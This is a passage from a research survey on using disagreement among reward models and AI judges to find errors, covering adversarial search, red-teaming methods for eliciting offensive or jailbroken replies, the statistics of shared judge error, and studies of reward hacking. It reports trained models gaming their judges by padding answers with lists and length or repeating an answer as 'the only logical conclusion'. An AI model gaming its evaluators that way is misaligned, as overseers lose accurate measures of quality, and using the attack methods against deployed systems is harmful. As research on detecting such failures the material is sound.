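An effective search can therefore do without disagreement between reward models, but it needs some separate indication of the right answer. Here that comes from the language model that writes the response. This search also finds good responses that the target underrates, which Adv-RM's objective ignores.

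### Searching for a model that disagrees

Adv-RM needs a second model that differs from the target in useful ways, and ordinary ensembles may not supply one. Training tends to pick up the features most strongly associated with the right answer, so models trained from different random starting points often rely on the same features. They can agree on a new input even though other models that fit the training data just as well would give a different answer.

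Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, search for those other models directly. Their method, QUAM, takes an existing model with weights $w$ and an input $x$, and looks for a change $\delta$ to the weights that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,w+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(w\mid\mathcal D)-\log p(w+\delta\mid\mathcal D)\le\gamma.$$

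$D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, $\mathcal D$ is the training data, and $\gamma$ is a small allowance. The search changes the prediction for this input as much as it can while keeping the model almost as plausible given the training data. If it finds a very different prediction, the data did not determine the answer. Unguided searches kept finding similar alternatives, so Schweighofer and colleagues ran a separate search for each possible answer.

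They tested QUAM on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen problem image gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Problem images | Uncertainty from one model's output | Ensemble of separately trained models | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the 1,000 classes (ImageNet-O) | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
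| Hard photos of known classes (ImageNet-A) | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Ordinary misclassified photos | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A consist of images that standard classifiers get wrong with high confidence. QUAM's result on ImageNet-O suggests that searching for a model that disagrees can reveal some confident errors that an ordinary ensemble misses, but QUAM only tied with the ensemble on ImageNet-A. The ensemble did worse than a single model's own output on ordinary mistakes.

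QUAM has to search anew for every input, and in these tests it ran up to 1,000 searches per photograph. Schweighofer and colleagues kept the computing manageable by changing only the network's last layer. Running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A took less computing than training one more ensemble member, and with equal computing it beat switching off random neurons, a method that normally needs less. QUAM is therefore practical for a shortlist of important cases, but probably not for millions of outputs a day. It also cannot help if the training data support the wrong answer, because models that fit the data will then tend to repeat the error.

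### Using the tester's uncertainty

A search can also use uncertainty about where the failures are, as CART did to choose which risk category to test next. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) do this for individual prompts, searching for ones that make a chatbot say something offensive. An automatic classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as offensive.

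After each batch of tests, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for every untested prompt and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Prompts similar to ones already tested have small standard deviations. The method then chooses prompts by expected improvement,

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(f(x)-f^{+},\,0)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown score and $f^{+}$ is the best result so far. Lee and colleagues cap past scores at 0 when computing $f^{+}$, so one extremely offensive reply does not make the others seem worthless. They also subtract a penalty for prompts that resemble earlier successes.

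Leaving that penalty aside, suppose $f^{+}$ is 0. A prompt with a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.0004. A prompt with a worse predicted score of −0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.084, about 200 times as much. The method tests the second prompt because it has a realistic chance of success. A prompt with the same standard deviation but a predicted score of −0.9 would rank much lower, although a rule based on uncertainty alone would rank the two equally.

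### Comparisons with equal budgets

A direct test of the combined approach would give the same number of queries to three methods: choosing the most uncertain inputs, searching adversarially without using uncertainty, and searching adversarially with it. Few equal-budget comparisons exist, and none of the three below tests choosing inputs by uncertainty alone.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with random choice and with ranking prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves are. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o agent at 70 airline customer-service tasks to compare ways of choosing which task to run next. It weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by seriousness and reported results as a percentage of the best possible total. Its Thompson sampling is the method CART used, weighted by the seriousness of a failure.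 Its "greedy" rule uses the same information but mostly picks the task with the highest product of observed failure rate and seriousness.

| Test | Budget | Random | Rule that largely ignores uncertainty | Search using uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, machine-written prompts | 20,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% (offensive prompts) | 12.4% |
| BlenderBot, prompts written to provoke it | 20,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% (offensive prompts) | 57.5% |
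| GPT-3, toxic continuations | 10,000 | 34.1% | 24.0% (offensive prompts) | 59.1% |
| Airline agent | 50 | 23.9% | 82.1% (greedy) | 81.8% |
| Airline agent | 100 | 26.3% | 81.3% (greedy) | 77.7% |
| Airline agent | 300 | 36.5% | 82.5% (greedy) | 90.3% |

In the first three rows, the percentages are the share of queries that produced a failure. The search always beat random choice, but its advantage over a sensible fixed ranking ranged from almost nothing to 35 points. Letting the search replace words in the prompts helped far more on the machine-written set, where the success rate rose to about 40%. Much of the benefit there came from generating new inputs rather than choosing well among existing ones.

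The airline tests better isolate the value of uncertainty. Thompson sampling did no better than the greedy rule with 50 trials, did worse with 100, and was clearly ahead only with 300. A version that also used features of each task, such as whether it involved a payment, reached 86% with 50 trials, while spreading the trials evenly reached 25%. The greedy rule also learns where failures occur and how serious they are, and it reached 82%, so most of that gap comes from this learning.

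In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. In their main experiment, a simulated agent pushes a block towards a goal, and the search looks for starting positions that lead to bad predictions. With 64 queries out of 12,016 possible positions, random search found an error above a set threshold in 10.9% of runs. A search that added a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted error succeeded in 40.6%. Their method, BasinLens, which also tries small changes to the worst positions found so far, succeeded in 54.7%, though the difference between these last two results could be due to chance.

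In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues checked the immediate neighbours of the worst positions. The average error there was 1.25, compared with 0.55 around random positions, so the search had found failure regions rather than isolated bad results. In four tests on Atari games, however, the best method was either random search or the simpler search that used uncertainty.

The comparison between Adv-RM and over-optimisation is closer to a test of what disagreement adds, because both train a language model against the same target. But the methods did not have equal resources. Adv-RM, for example, chose the best of four attempts per prompt, while TextFooler chose from at least 50. The evidence so far supports using disagreement to steer a search, but it does not show how much a team would gain over a search that used the same resources without it.

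### Different signals, different failures

Even if neither kind of search is better overall, a team might gain by running both. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) is a study of language models that refuse harmful requests. A model may refuse and still give a harmful reply a substantial probability, so another sample from the same prompt could be harmful. Kapoor and colleagues estimate this probability by following the model's most likely continuations for a few tokens. The estimate measures how settled the refusal is within one model and doesn't use an ensemble.

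They used it to steer an existing attack that writes several prompts at a time and discards the least promising. The usual version chooses which to discard using an AI judge's ratings of the model's replies. Against a DeepSeek model, the judge-guided search succeeded in 64% of 120 runs, the probability-guided search in 73%, and at least one of the two in 82%. Against a Mistral model, the judge-guided search succeeded in 66%, the probability-guided search in 63%, and at least one of the two in 74%.

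The two signals evidently lead to partly different failures, but running both searches takes about twice as much compute as running one. The fair comparison is with running the judge-guided search twice, using different random choices, because the second run would also have found some new failures.

The probability was much less useful for choosing which prompt to submit at the end. When it was used for that choice as well, success against the DeepSeek model fell from 73% to 32%. Part of the drop comes from the test's design, because the judge that otherwise chose the final prompt also decided whether the attack had succeeded.

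## Why an ensemble cannot see an error that all its members share

Adv-RM, like any other search or ranking based on disagreement, can miss errors that all the reward models share. If every member of an ensemble adds the same amount to a response's score, the average rises by that amount and the differences between members stay the same. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out how much damage such an error can do when a search selects the responses with the highest average score. Their ensemble members, which they call judges, can be reward models or language models that grade responses.

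### Risk and disagreement

Suppose $J$ judges score the same response on a common scale. Judge $j$'s score is

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. If every judge overrates long answers, the extra points for length are part of $c$. If only one judge marks down bullet points, that is part of its $u_j$.

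Assume that $c$ and the $u_j$ average zero over the possible responses to a prompt and are independent of one another. Each judge's total error has variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $\rho$ of it is shared, so $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then also $\rho$.

Averaging the scores leaves $c$ untouched and divides the variance of the judges' own errors by $J$. The average's error $\bar e$ therefore has variance

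$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

Disagreement $D$ is the variance of the scores across the judges. Both $q$ and $c$ cancel when one subtracts the average, which leaves only $u_j-\bar u$. By the usual formula for variance around a sample mean,

$$\mathbb E[D]=\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

If four judges each have error variance $\sigma^2=1$ and their errors have pairwise correlation $\rho=0.8$, the error of their average has variance 0.85 and their expected disagreement is 0.15. If $\rho=0$, the variance is 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. The correlated judges agree more but are more exploitable, because the error variance of their average is 3.4 times as large.

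Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed in the 1990s that the squared error of an ensemble's average always equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement. If the members' mean squared error stays the same, the average gets worse as they agree more. Since the average's squared error can't be negative, the members' mean squared error is at least as large as their disagreement, but it may be much larger.

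The table adds two more panels of four judges, in which the members' total error is no longer fixed at 1.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of each judge's own error | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

A disagreement of 0.15 is compatible with an error variance of 0.05 or 0.85. Ranking inputs by disagreement finds the riskier ones if the inputs differ mainly in the judges' individual errors, because a disagreement of 0.75 then goes with an error variance of 0.25, and a disagreement of 0.15 with 0.05. The ranking is useless if the inputs differ mainly in the error the judges share.

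Adding judges does little about shared error. With $\rho=0.8$, going from four judges to 100 lowers the variance only from 0.85 to 0.802, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.8. The effective number of independent judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, rises only from 1.18 to 1.25. Real panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the effective size of a nine-judge panel at 2.18.

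Disagreement can also be high for a harmless reason. Suppose two of the four judges score every response to a prompt one point too high and the other two score them one point too low. Disagreement on that prompt rises by 1, but the ranking of the responses doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting the judges on a common scale overall doesn't remove such offsets on particular prompts.

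### The identification limit

One might hope that some cleverer statistic of the scores would reveal the shared error. None can, and the proof takes a few lines. Choose any amount $h$ for each response, positive for some and negative for others, so that it averages zero. Add it to quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$q'=q+h,\qquad c'=c-h.$$

Every score is the same as before, because $q'+c'+u_j=q+c+u_j$. So any quantity that a team computes from the scores alone is also the same, including disagreement, a correlation matrix or the output of a neural network trained on the scores. But the average's error has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e-h$. The scores are consistent with both accounts, so the team can't use them to determine which is true.

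For example, if all four judges score one essay two points above another, the first essay may be two points better, or the essays may be equally good and every judge may have added two points for length.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for answers that are simply right or wrong. If two graders disagree on a test, they can't both be perfect, but if they agree on everything, any score from 0% to 100% remains possible. Disagreement can support fairly specific conclusions. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could choose either answer or a tie. One called ten pairs ties and the other called three. Corrada-Emmanuel could show from each grader's totals, without an answer key, that at least one grader was right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the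 three verdicts. The worst true figure was 14%, so this bound understated the problem.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured the effect of removing an error that six language models shared. The models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real respondents. For each answer option, Zerhoudi took the models' average error in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the mean error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement among the models did not change, because the correction moved all six models' estimates by the same amount. Measuring disagreement therefore could not have revealed this third of the original error.

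### Assumptions that replace an anchor

A team without an external anchor can still estimate the error if it assumes something about the error's structure. The simplest assumption is that judges make independent errors. The covariance between two judges' scores then equals the variance of true quality, and the remaining variance in each judge's scores is error. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) similarly uses independence to recover each classifier's accuracy from predictions alone.

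If the assumption is false, the method counts shared error as quality. Suppose true quality has variance 1 and the judges have the errors in the table's top row. The covariance between two judges is then 1.8, so the team concludes that quality has variance 1.8 and each judge's error has variance 0.2. From this, the team calculates that the average of four judges has an error variance of 0.05, but the true figure is 0.85.

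*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption. Its method allows for several factors that influence many judges at once, such as quality and length, and uses the correlations between judges to separate them. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality. On 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. But an optimiser could produce responses that vary far more in a feature the judges overrate than in quality, and the strongest factor would then be the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality when the default may not hold, which again relies on information from outside the ensemble.

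*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the related result that a single classifier's error rate on a new kind of data cannot be determined from unlabelled inputs without assumptions about how labels relate to inputs.

### What a search can exploit

Selecting responses by score favors overrated ones, so errors that average zero across all responses are positive on average among those selected. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example with only one candidate. A proposed change makes a system worse by one unit, and the team measures the effect with normally distributed noise of mean zero and standard deviation one. If the team adopts the change only when the measured effect is positive, which happens about one time in six, the measurement overstates the adopted change's effect by 1.53 units on average.

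Afrin and Shihab study best-of-$K$ selection, in which a language model writes $K$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. That score can overstate the response's quality by no more than the largest scoring error among the $K$ responses, so a bound on that error also bounds the overstatement.

The bound assumes that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Formally, the average's error $z_k$ on each candidate must satisfy $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda z_k}]\le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Then, for any positive $\lambda$,

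$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E[\max_k z_k]}\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda \max_k z_k}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\;\le\;K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\max_k z_k]\le\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

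The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

If the errors are normal, $v$ is the variance of the error in the judges' average. With $K=32$, the expected overstatement is at most about 2.4 for the four judges with $\rho=0.8$ and 1.3 for the four independent ones. These limits grow slowly with $K$, so the limit for the independent judges would reach 2.4 only at $K=131{,}072$. Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.8 would lower the limit of 2.4 only to about 2.35, no matter how many were added.

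These are upper limits, and the typical damage is smaller. Suppose quality is also normal, with variance 1, and independent of the errors. The chosen response's score then overstates its quality by an average of 1.29 with the correlated judges and 0.46 with the independent ones. Its true quality averages 1.52 above that of the average response with the correlated judges and 1.85 with the independent ones, compared with 2.07 for a perfect judge. The search still helps in both cases, but with the correlated judges it loses about a quarter of the possible gain.

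That reassuring result depends on large errors being rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It proves that optimisation can raise true quality without limit if the errors are independent of quality and large ones are rare enough. If the errors have heavy tails, so that extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution, training can reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds a similar division for best-of-$K$ selection with bounded scores. Depending on the tail of the errors, more search keeps improving quality, stops helping, or returns quality to the average of an unselected response.

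A team can't tell how often all its judges are wrong together by measuring the correlations between pairs of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for right-or-wrong answers. Suppose three judges are each wrong half of the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated. If all three judges' errors are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong judges is always odd, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, they are all wrong on one question in four. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely patterns, they are never all wrong together.

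A search cannot exploit some shared errors. If the judges overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels when the system compares those responses. Zerhoudi found a similar effect in the survey data, where much of the shared error was the same in every country. Disagreement was better at identifying invalid estimates of the difference between two countries than invalid estimates for one country. An invalid estimate had higher disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time for differences and 71% for single countries.

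The bound allows candidates to depend on one another and the search to react to earlier scores. But given everything observed so far, each new candidate's error must still average zero and have tails no heavier than before. An attacker who notices that the judges overrate long answers will write long ones, whose errors average well above zero. Afrin and Shihab say that repeated training against the judges can break the condition in the same way, so the guarantee doesn't cover the optimisers usually involved in reward hacking.

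### When the anchor is also wrong

An external anchor gets around the identification limit by supplying a value for $q$. In practice, the anchor is often another model or a hurried human rater, which has its own error $\eta$. Each judge's measured error is then $c+u_j-\eta$, and because $\eta$ is the same for every judge, it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share.

If $\eta$ is independent of the judges' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, the measured variance of the average's error rises by $\tau^2$, but the judges' disagreement doesn't change. An anchor with an error variance of 0.6 would make the four independent judges appear to have a risk of 0.85, the same as the correlated judges.

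Two anchors can solve this problem. Measure the average's error against each anchor separately and take the covariance of the two measurements:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar e).$$

With two anchors, the anchors' errors don't bias the estimate, provided they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and anchor noise of variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

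An anchor that shares the judges' bias is more dangerous because it makes the risk look smaller. If the anchor is a held-out language model that overrates long answers as much as the judges do, subtracting its score from theirs removes the shared error from the measurement.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure this contamination. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, and lets anchor $k$ contain some fraction $\lambda_k$ of the judges' shared error. Let $G$ be the covariance between two judges, $M_k$ the covariance between the judges' average and anchor $k$, and $P$ the covariance between the anchors. Then

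$$\operatorname{Var}(q)=\frac{GP-M_1M_2}{G+P-M_1-M_2},$$

and the variance of the shared error is $G-\operatorname{Var}(q)$. Suppose quality has variance 1, the shared error has variance 0.8, one anchor contains half of that error and the other contains none. The four covariances are $G=1.8$, $M_1=1.4$, $M_2=1$ and $P=1$, and the formula correctly returns 1.

The formula assumes there is only one shared error. It would count a second bias that affected all the judges and anchors equally as quality, so the identification limit still applies even with anchors. Sunkavalli also advises against using the method when all the judges share a prompt template, since the template could introduce an error that no test within the panel can detect. The method first checks whether the data fit the model. Sunkavalli ran this check on a group of human raters and a panel of language models from six providers,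 and both failed it.

### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their formulas on simulated errors drawn from a normal distribution, and no average exceeded its bound in any of 120 settings. This tests the mathematics and the code but not how real judges behave.

They then had a small language model write 32 responses to each prompt and used reward models as judges to choose the best, with a separate reward model as the anchor. Averaging four judges instead of using one lowered the variance of the error from 1.80 to 1.09, about as much as averaging 1.6 independent judges would. Overrating of the chosen response fell by a third, from 1.19 to 0.80. But the gap in quality between the chosen response and the best of the 32 fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. All these figures depend on the anchor, and independent noise in it would make the judges look more correlated than they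 are.

The choice of anchor mattered a great deal in another test. Two reward models from different families ranked answers to school mathematics problems somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts, and the scores alone were not enough to tell which.

School mathematics problems have exact answers, so the next experiment measured quality by correctness. The model that wrote the 32 candidates was right only 3% of the time. On 120 test problems, the average of five reward models picked a correct answer for 10%, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model and about 37% for a perfect selector. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average raised its result to 10.8%, which is one more problem. CARE did no better than the plain average. With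 so few correct answers to find, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the methods.

A small pilot also compared prompts chosen for high disagreement with random prompts as a source of training data for a language model. The model's final score was slightly higher with the high-disagreement prompts, but with only three training runs per method, the result was inconclusive.

Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the error of a chosen answer without assuming anything about the tails except that scores stay within a fixed range. Their certificate estimates the variance of the average's error from $m$ pairs of candidates and adds a margin for sampling error. It then puts the result, $v$, into

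$$\sqrt{2v\ln(K/\delta)}+\frac{c_{\max}}{3}\ln(K/\delta),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest error the score range allows and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails during the search.

They had 80 pairs and used $c_{\max}=2$ and $\delta=0.025$. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin was 0.61, about 36 times as large. At $K=32$ the formula gives a limit of roughly 7.8. No error could exceed 2 anyway, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. This was true for all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rules and search sizes they tried.

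Afrin and Shihab calculate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to shrink the margin to the size of the estimate. Even that would not be enough at $K=32$, because the right-hand term of the formula is 4.8 regardless of the number of pairs. A sharper bound in the paper's appendix gives about 2.9 when the variance is exactly 0.017, which is still above 2. If large errors were as rare as under a normal distribution, the same variance would give a limit of 0.49.

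## How often reward models and AI judges share their errors

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a useful guide only if they share a small fraction of their error. The variance formulas don't give that fraction. Researchers have estimated it by comparing models with human labels, answer keys, or a larger model treated as the truth.

### Reward models fine-tuned from one language model

Gleave and Irving got a discouraging early result when they tried to use an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, so that a reward model could learn from fewer comparisons. Every member of the ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, with its own new, random final layer. Training adjusted the whole network, using a separate random half of the comparisons for each member.

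One experiment compared four ways of choosing 4,096 pairs of summaries to label. At each step, a method picked one of 16 random pairs. The baseline picked at random. Uncertainty sampling picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to fifty-fifty. Thompson sampling drew one member of the ensemble at random and picked the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. The last method picked the pair with the greatest variance across the members. Over five training runs each, none of the other three significantly beat random choice.

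Uncertainty sampling probably failed because people often disagree about which summary is better, and much more on some pairs than on others. The least certain pairs therefore tended to have noisy labels. Variance across the ensemble should have avoided this problem, but it was too weakly correlated with error. The correlation was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

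Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. If so, there is a trade-off, because staying close to that model also lets fine-tuning work with few labels. They also note that choosing pairs at random may be hard to beat on such a narrow task, and that their methods could only choose among existing pairs, although new ones might have been more informative.

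Christiano and colleagues had used a similar variance method in 2017 to train reward models for simulated robots and Atari games. According to Gleave and Irving, it reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Those reward models were trained from scratch, so they didn't share a pretrained model. But the tasks were also very different, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

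### Changing the pretraining seed

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that effect directly. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model learns from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

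The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but they diverged when selecting responses. When two of the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% if they did not. A reward model scored its own choices 2.21 points above the average summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those choices 1.96 points above average, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 points above. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore share some errors that a model from another run would expose.

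Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also selected better responses. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five of the largest reward models.

| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
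| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Penalising disagreement between reward models did not help here. When Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average, the results with different pretraining seeds fell slightly, to 89.5% and 79.7%.

Training a language model against the ensembles still produced reward hacking. Assistants began to write about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

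The ensemble's members rewarded the same features, so averaging them didn't help, even though they didn't all have the error to the same degree. Training against three of the five reward models individually raised the share of responses formatted as lists to about half, and training against the average of all five did the same. Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Training moves the outputs far from that data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

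The larger reward model that measured success was trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of these errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking when it compared the responses.

### A more favourable result

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They tried two cautious ways to combine the scores, either taking the lowest of the five or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

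With either cautious rule, true quality did not decline even when the system chose the best of 12,500 responses. When the training labels had no errors, final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the gain was about 75%, and averaging the five scores no longer prevented a decline. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality.

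The set-up left out an important source of shared error. One large reward model supplied both the training labels and the final measure of quality, so any bias in its labels counted as quality. The flipped labels were random, so the ensemble members could not learn a consistent preference for the wrong thing from them. Models can learn one from human labellers, as they did from the hurried ones who favoured copied sentences. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences, found more reward hacking.

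### Training against a panel of judges

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. The model's reward depended on the probability that a judge assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

At first the model judged its own work, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when it was trained with an answer key. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and declare it the only logical conclusion.

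Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way, because the model found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted. These judges were far more varied than reward models that differ only in their seeds, but they were small, and one was changing along with the model it judged. Since the reward was a plain average, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty for disagreement would have delayed the collapse.

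### How many votes a panel is worth

Shared error is easier to picture as the number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to, or its effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, measures this number for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

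Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on each item and correlated the results for every pair of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth the 2.18 independent votes mentioned earlier. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's counts imply that all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers, so their disagreement would have flagged those items.

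Disagreement was still informative overall. The panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the 681 items with any disagreement and on 9% of the 319 unanimous ones. Reviewing every disputed item would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have meant checking two thirds of the items. The other 29 errors were unanimous. If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

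Ambiguous sentences explain little of the judges' shared error. Kohli simulated independent judges who struggled with the same items as people did. By majority vote, they would have reached about 94% accuracy, compared with the panel's actual 72%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and a fully independent one, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

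Panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes in the same tests. That comparison favours people because the tests treated the majority's answer as correct, so an error that most annotators shared would not count as an error.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger panel at Amazon. Its 21 judges (seven model families with three prompts each) checked whether descriptions of 12,726 products supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The table compares this panel with Kohli's four tests.

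| Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, other sentences | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation of a short story | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot replies | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Product attributes | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% | about 93% |

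In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but a team would need the correct answers to know which judge was best. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate their reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

The Amazon panel did better than any of its members. An expert checked 100 of its unanimous verdicts and overturned none, but overturned 12 of 300 verdicts on which the judges had disagreed. Finding no errors in 100 verdicts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The audit also covered only verdicts that matched the label the product text had been generated to fit. Because the label came from outside the panel, requiring a match had probably already removed some shared errors. Even so, a low effective number of votes doesn't make every unanimous verdict suspect,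 since judges have few errors to share when the task is easy.

### Wrong answers that match

The most extensive evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

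Models' wrong answers tend to match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, based on how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. But a reviewer who relies on disagreement to find errors will likely miss a shared error whatever caused it.

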